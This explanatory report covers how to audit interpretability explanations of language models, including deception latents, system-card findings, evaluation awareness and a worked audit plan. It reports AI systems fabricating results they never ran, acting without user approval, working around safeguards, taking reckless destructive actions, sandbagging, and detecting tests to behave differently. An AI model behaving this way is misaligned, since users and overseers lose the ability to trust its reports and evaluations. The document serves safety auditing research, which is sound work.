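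This setup is easier than a real audit, because an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know which ten answers to start from. It also shows that suitable inputs alone don't make white-box tools reliable.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO for making test models, followed by moving the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

At q = 1 the model keeps all of its training, and at q = 0 it is the original model. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rarely to be useful at 0.6 or below. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original model's.

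They advise against mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, because this made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Half the training conversations for *AuditBench*'s demonstration-trained models were ordinary. This mixture, rather than the planted behaviour, might explain some of the difficulty of auditing those models, although nobody has tested that.

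### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use these tools on commercial models, whose faults nobody planted. They report the results in *system cards*, which describe a model's testing at release. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with activation oracles, SAE latents and attribution graphs (which trace how a model reaches its output on one prompt).

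Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, explains in more detail which transcripts it used. It uses a *natural language autoencoder*. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, this tool has two modules trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original, so a description could in principle help to rebuild an activation and still misdescribe it.

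A Claude-based investigator used this tool to read transcripts, looking for places where the model's activations differed from what it had written. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through training. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed.

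The card lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model considers important and taking an action as if the user had approved it. Its two worked examples differ in how well other evidence supports them:

- In a coding session, the model wrote that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool's descriptions indicated that it had never run anything and was inventing the result. The session had no tools for executing code, so the descriptions were correct about the missing run.
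- In a simulated emotional-support conversation lasting many months, the model behaved well, while the descriptions called the conversation a graded exercise. Nobody had mentioned grading. The only support in the transcript is that, much later, the model's visible reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a role-play or a test.

Anthropic concludes that the patterns are consistent with earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment concerns. According to the card, this conclusion is based on reviews of flagged transcripts, using activations from an early snapshot. The card doesn't give the number of transcripts or the frequency of each pattern, so readers can't work out how common any pattern is.

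Reading flagged transcripts makes sense because bad behaviour can be too rare for random sampling to catch. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found it working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one case on average. If reviewers find nothing severe in the most suspicious transcripts, that gives some reassurance about the rest. But it doesn't rule out behaviour that looks harmless from outside, which is where white-box tools are most needed.

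The same card uses random samples in its search for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. A grading model that saw only what the tested model wrote reviewed 300 random transcripts from cybersecurity tests and 500 from tests on chemical and biological weapons, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Finding no higher rating among the 300 implies, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 1 percent of transcripts from the cybersecurity tests would get one. The same calculation can't be done for the white-box findings, because their transcripts weren't a random sample.

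The use of an early snapshot is a separate limitation, because later training can change when a model's latents fire. Galichin and colleagues found such changes when they compared base and chat models. Repeating the analysis on the same transcripts with the released model would show whether the patterns persisted.

A summary can leave out which cases an interpretability analysis covered. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The sentence describes the model's actions in general, but the analyses can only have covered particular ones, and an auditor who wants to rely on the sentence needs to know which.

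Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a behavioural audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, now including long tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. The company acknowledges that the testing still has limits. Outside testing may not check the same claims. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and its summary explicitly does not assess the model's alignment.

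The evidence for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November also included interpretability, alongside monitoring during training, internal transcripts and external tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These models said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, so activations recorded in tests may poorly predict activations in ordinary use.

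Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the context-dependent kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. This difference fits the *AuditBench* results, in which the agent usually found a concern for animal welfare by chat alone but rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. To look for context-dependent behaviour with white-box tools, an auditor could randomly sample unflagged transcripts from each main use of the model, read the released model's activations on them, and report how many transcripts they checked for each use.

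## Choosing the shifts an audit should test

Deployment differs from any research dataset in more ways than an auditor can test, so the auditor should choose tests based on the decision that depends on the explanation. Suppose a company wants to replace human review of its support chats with a monitor that reads one SAE latent. That decision depends on the claim that the latent fires when the model deceives a customer, so the auditor looks for differences between the developer's examples and the company's chats that could make the claim false. If the examples are all in English and a third of customers write in Spanish, language is an obvious difference to test. The time of day also differs, but it can't affect the model unless it appears in the prompt.

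### Separating an explanation from its rivals

Two explanations can agree on all the data so far and disagree on new data. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald anyone has seen fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". Only looking at an emerald after that date can settle which is true.

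A shift is useful to an auditor if the proposed explanation and a named rival predict different results. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose the rival is that the latent responds to English words about concealment. If the proposed explanation gives a 90 percent chance of passing a test in Spanish and the rival gives 10 percent, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. If the auditor rewords the English sentences but keeps the words about concealment, both explanations predict a pass, and the odds stay the same however many sentences the test contains.

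The number of possible rival explanations is unlimited, so an auditor can start with the simple ones. Aaronson and colleagues likewise prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. Some simple rivals involve a property that accompanied the concept throughout the original data, such as an instruction to lie. Others involve a property that never varied in that data, such as the language, and these matter only if the property changes in deployment.

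| What changes | Rival explanation | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Source and topic | The component responds to one collection's subject or wording | The same concept in a source nobody used to find or label the component |
| Language | It responds to particular words or an alphabet | The same sentences in translation, checked by native speakers |
| Length | It responds only when the concept fills much of the input | The same passage alone and inside a long document |
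| Number of turns | It responds to the latest message, whatever came before | The same facts in one message and spread over 20 turns |
| Product surface | It responds to one product's standing instructions or layout | The same request through a chat app and a coding assistant |
| Concept frequency | It responds to something broader that rarely occurred without the concept in the original data | The original examples of the concept among many more ordinary inputs |
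| Fine-tuning or model update | It played this role only in the earlier version | The same inputs through both versions |
| Tool use | It responds to what users type, but not to what tools return | The same information typed by a user and returned by a search |
| Test against real use | It responds this way only in situations that look like tests | The same tasks in real sessions and in simulated ones |

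Changing one property at a time shows which property causes a failure. The long-prompt tests of the Gemini probes changed length, and another test replaced names with letters in the prompts used to find a circuit. But deployment changes many properties together. Nine properties with two settings each give 512 combinations, and an explanation can hold under each change alone but fail when two occur together. Tracking each property's frequency separately can miss such a shift, because how often properties occur together can change while their individual frequencies stay the same. An auditor therefore also needs a random sample of real inputs, in which the combinations occur at their natural rates.

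### Whether models can tell tests from real use

The last row of the table is unusual because the model may detect the change, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a test is weaker evidence about deployment if the model detects the test and behaves differently because of it.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The best AUC was 0.83, below a human baseline of about 0.92. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or to score it, and the share of answers that pointed to a test became the transcript's score. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest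 model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, though several newer Claude models have been released since.

Some of this success may come from how the researchers assembled the transcripts. About 76 percent of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56 percent of the real ones. A rule that calls every chat a test and every coding session real would have an AUC of 0.60 on this collection, so this imbalance can explain only part of the result. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged real coding sessions written by one another, the author's identity accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. Replacing the last few messages with ones the judging model had written did not remove the effect.

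Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't make the distinction when asked is unlikely to make it without being asked. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started from records of its own use of Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model summarised each session as a task, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and generated the tools' responses. They then showed models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model chose correctly in 62 percent of pairs, and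 most did worse than chance.

Sessions that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research used the same simulated environment, but every model tested still found them more test-like than real sessions. A realistic user and realistic tools did not prevent this, apparently because the task itself looked suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that this recognition matters less if the model gets the same tasks in deployment, because it would be just as suspicious there. Nobody can check whether that is true of dangerous tasks that no customer has yet given a model.

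One weakness is that all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. Given what Li and colleagues found about authorship, this could have made the simulations look more or less realistic than they were. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may detect simulations more easily.

Waiting for a model to mention a test is not a reliable alternative. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 93.9 percent of six other models' responses to an honesty test showed no stated awareness of being tested, although probes on the models' activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones.

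### What the internal signals respond to

Those probes could be detecting the format of benchmark prompts rather than whether a prompt is a test. Benchmark prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions or neatly worded problems, and people rarely write to a chatbot that way. To separate the two properties, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real users' prompts in benchmark format and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as test prompts in a casual format. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

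| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real prompts in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained only on the first and third kinds, had learned to detect the benchmark layout. Rewriting real prompts in a formal, academic style without that layout had almost no effect, so the layout was responsible, not the style.

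Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer predicts the label, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. She evaluated the improved probe on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise those sources. When she ran it on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, it classified none of them as tests. These prompts were written for tests, although many look like requests a malicious user might make. Holding out whole sources during training would show whether the probe had learned anything more general.

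Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's four kinds of prompt in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* to test whether open models could themselves tell tests from real use. The best of 37 models had an AUC of 0.714 on chat transcripts, but the best of 32 reached only 0.622 on the controlled prompts. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

They also found an internal signal that looks much more robust. They trained a probe on some questions from a set and tested it on reworded versions of other questions from that set. The probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, while Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the task fell from 0.575 to 0.338. Because the rewording kept the meaning of each question, the probe could still have relied on subject matter that differed between the test questions and the others, so this result doesn't contradict Devbunova's.

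Across the models, the ability to detect tests in ordinary transcripts did not correlate significantly with the ability to detect them when format was controlled, or with the strength of the internal signal. A single score for evaluation awareness would therefore hide differences an auditor needs to know about.

It is also unclear whether models behave better or worse when they detect a test. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests, 13.2 percent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent when it added that the situation was real. If models behaved better in tests, saying that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector for "deployment" to the activations at three layers made attacks succeed less often, and adding one for "evaluation" made them succeed more often. Random vectors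 did neither. On these results, a test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, although Nayan and colleagues describe safety scores as optimistic.

### Explanations established only on tests

Suppose every example used to explain the deception latent came from a test. The proposed explanation is that the latent fires when the model deceives. A rival explanation is that it fires when the model deceives in a situation that looks like a test. Both explanations make the same predictions on every test, so running more tests can't distinguish them, just as examining more emeralds before 2030 can't distinguish green from grue. This problem can arise even if the model behaves the same way whether or not a situation looks like a test, because the latent only has to depend on whatever marks the situation as a test.

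An auditor without access to real sessions can still get weak evidence by sorting the tests by how artificial they look. If the latent detects 85 percent of lies in the most artificial quarter and 60 percent in the most realistic quarter, it will probably do worse in real use. If the detection rate doesn't change with realism, the rival explanation becomes less likely. But realistic tests may also differ from artificial ones in length or topic, so the auditor should compare tests that are otherwise similar.

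An auditor with access to real sessions can use the method of Souly and colleagues and measure the latent on three kinds of data: ordinary tasks in real use, the same tasks in simulation, and dangerous tasks in simulation. If the latent responds differently to the first two, the simulation itself affects it. If it responds the same way, the simulation is probably adequate for ordinary tasks. The auditor most wants to know about dangerous tasks in real use, which this method doesn't test, and so has to assume that a simulation that doesn't affect the latent on ordinary tasks doesn't affect it on dangerous ones either.

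Real sessions are seldom labeled for deception, but auditors can use the logs to label some of them. If a model tells a user that it ran a program and the log has no record of the run, the statement is false. People need to review these statements because some will be mistakes rather than lies, but the examples come from real use and were not written for a test.

### An audit plan for a deception latent

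The plan below is an invented example. The developer found the latent on role-play prompts and wants to use it as a monitor. The auditor begins by writing down the claim with its scope:

> In version 3 of the model, the latent exceeds its threshold on at least 70 percent of replies that knowingly mislead a user and on at most 2 percent of honest replies. This holds whether the reply is in English or Spanish, and whether it comes from the support chat or the coding assistant.

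The auditor also needs a separate test of whether the model gave a false reply knowingly. The auditor could count a false reply as deceptive only if the model answers correctly when asked the same question neutrally in a separate conversation. This test is imperfect because the surrounding conversation can also change the answer the model arrives at.

Next, the auditor lists the rivals and finds examples that separate each one from deception.

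| Rival: the latent fires when … | Separating examples | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| the prompt asks for a lie | Honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt | It fires on both |
| the reply is false | Honest mistakes | It fires on them |
| the reply breaks an instruction | Honest replies that ignore a formatting rule | It fires on them |
| the subject is secrecy or fraud | Honest answers about famous frauds | It fires on them |
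| the situation looks like a test | False claims found in real session logs | It stays silent |

These worries are realistic, because the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had often learned to detect something about the prompt or the instructions instead of whether the model was lying.

The auditor then divides the data by source before any tuning begins. The role-play data is used to set the threshold, as Kramár and colleagues did with separate validation data, and four other sources are held out for testing: support chats in English, support chats in Spanish, conversations of more than 30 turns, and coding sessions with tools. An English chat and its translation must stay on the same side of the division. If the developer adjusts the threshold to fix a failure on a held-out source, that source can no longer serve as a test, and the auditor needs a new one.

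To set the noise floor, the auditor can follow Rai and colleagues and count a drop only if it exceeds what resampling would produce. Suppose the latent catches 86 percent of 200 deceptive role-play replies. If the replies are independent, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of

√( 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 200 ) ≈ 0.035

Chance alone would produce a drop of more than 5.7 points in 5 percent of comparisons. With four sources, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1.25 percent per source raises the threshold to 7.8 points. If several replies come from the same conversation, the auditor should resample whole conversations, which usually raises the threshold further.

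If an audit relies only on a noise floor, smaller samples make a claim more likely to pass. With 20 replies per source, the floor would be about 25 points, so a source with a catch rate of 62 percent would show no detectable drop. The auditor should therefore also require the lower end of each source's 95 percent confidence interval to be above the claimed 70 percent.

The plan tests intervention as well as correlation. The auditor sets the latent to zero while the model answers and measures how much less often it deceives, then does the same with random latents that are about equally active. Nayan and colleagues recommend such random controls, along with checking that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Without that check, the auditor could mistake an incoherent model for a more honest one. The results might be as follows, with 200 deceptive and 2,000 honest replies per source.

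| Source | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | Fall in deception, latent removed | Fall in deception, random latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (used for the threshold) | 86% | 1% | 24 points | 2 points |
| Support chats, English | 83% | 1% | 21 points | 1 point |
| Support chats, Spanish | 79% | 1% | 19 points | 2 points |
| More than 30 turns | 81% | 1% | 3 points | 2 points |
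| Coding sessions with tools | 41% | 1% | 2 points | 2 points |

The latent's catch rate averages 71 percent across the four untouched sources, so a developer who reported only the average could say that the latent met its target. But it misses more than half of deceptive replies in coding sessions. Spanish passes because its seven-point drop is below the noise floor and the confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 73 to 85 percent.

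In long conversations the latent detects deception, but removing it changes little. The company could use it there as a monitor, but shouldn't claim that suppressing it would prevent deception. Conversely, a latent might contribute to some deception but be a poor monitor because the model can also deceive without it. The auditor should report all the rows and remove the coding assistant from the scope.

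### What a clean result proves

The separating examples in this plan are hand-picked, which makes them good at exposing failures. One clear failure refutes a claim that covers the context where it occurred. But passing hand-picked tests is weak evidence about how often the explanation fails in deployment. To estimate that rate, the auditor needs a random sample of deployment inputs.

Let a *context* be a setting in which the company uses the model, such as one customer's installation, and let p be the share of contexts in which the explanation fails. If the auditor draws n contexts at random, the probability that none of them is a failing one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

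p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 14 percent for 20 contexts without a failure and about 5 percent for 60. A single failure among the 60 raises it to nearly 8 percent.

This bound doesn't apply to hand-picked contexts, because the formula assumes that every context had the same chance of being selected. If the explanation fails only for customers who write in Korean and the auditor picks 60 who write in English, all 60 will pass, however many customers write in Korean. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent.

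The bound also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the test catches only 80 percent of failing contexts, the auditor has to divide the bound by 0.8, which gives about 17 percent for 20 contexts and 6 percent for 60. A context in which the model almost never deceives anyone may have too few examples to test, and the auditor should count it as untested rather than as a pass.

What p means depends on how the auditor draws the sample. Drawing customers with equal probability gives a bound on the share of customers affected, while drawing conversations and testing the context of each gives a bound on the share of traffic. Neither bound measures harm. If hospitals make up 4 percent of a company's customers, a 5 percent bound on the share of customers affected still allows failure at every hospital. Where some contexts are much more dangerous than others, the auditor should sample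 them separately and report a bound for each group.

### Uses that nobody can sample yet

A random sample covers only the contexts that exist when the auditor draws it. Customers may later use the model in ways nobody has thought of, and a sample of today's use can't support claims about those uses. An auditor therefore can't justify an unlimited global claim, but can still make a limited one that lapses when its stated conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A new tool, language or product would then be outside the claim's scope until someone tests it.

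Some changes happen gradually and unannounced, so the claim also needs monitoring. If the auditor tests 20 random contexts every month and the explanation starts to fail in 10 percent of contexts, the next sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in 2 percent, the chance is only 33 percent, and the problem could easily go unnoticed for several months. Monitoring also finds a failure only after the model is in use in the contexts where the explanation fails. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the company should block new uses until an auditor has tested them.

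Methods for choosing which shifts to test are still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that best practices, validated methods and even a shared vocabulary for monitoring deployed AI are nascent.

### Official requirements on external validity

Official guidance uses the term *external validity* for these questions, meaning that a test's results also hold outside the test. The most specific requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025). According to the European Commission, companies with the most advanced models can rely on this chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Enforcement is planned to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

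Companies that sign must ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code defines external validity as calibration good enough for results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company can demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how diverse it is. Several other provisions correspond to rows in the table of shifts:

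- Evaluations must match the expected use of the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools and surrounding software.
- Evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk of deception during a test. The code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming.
- References to a model mean the relevant versions of it, including the most advanced and the most widely used.
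- Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate.

These provisions of the code don't mention explanations of neurons, latents or circuits. An explanation that a company uses as evidence in a required evaluation would presumably have to meet the same standard, but the text is unclear on this. It also doesn't specify how many contexts to test, whether to choose them at random or what failure rate is acceptable. A company could document its test environment carefully and still have no estimate of how often an explanation fails in deployment.

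International guidance from July 2026 is narrower. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to reflect the conditions of real use as far as practical, including prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users, and doesn't cover how to interpret results.
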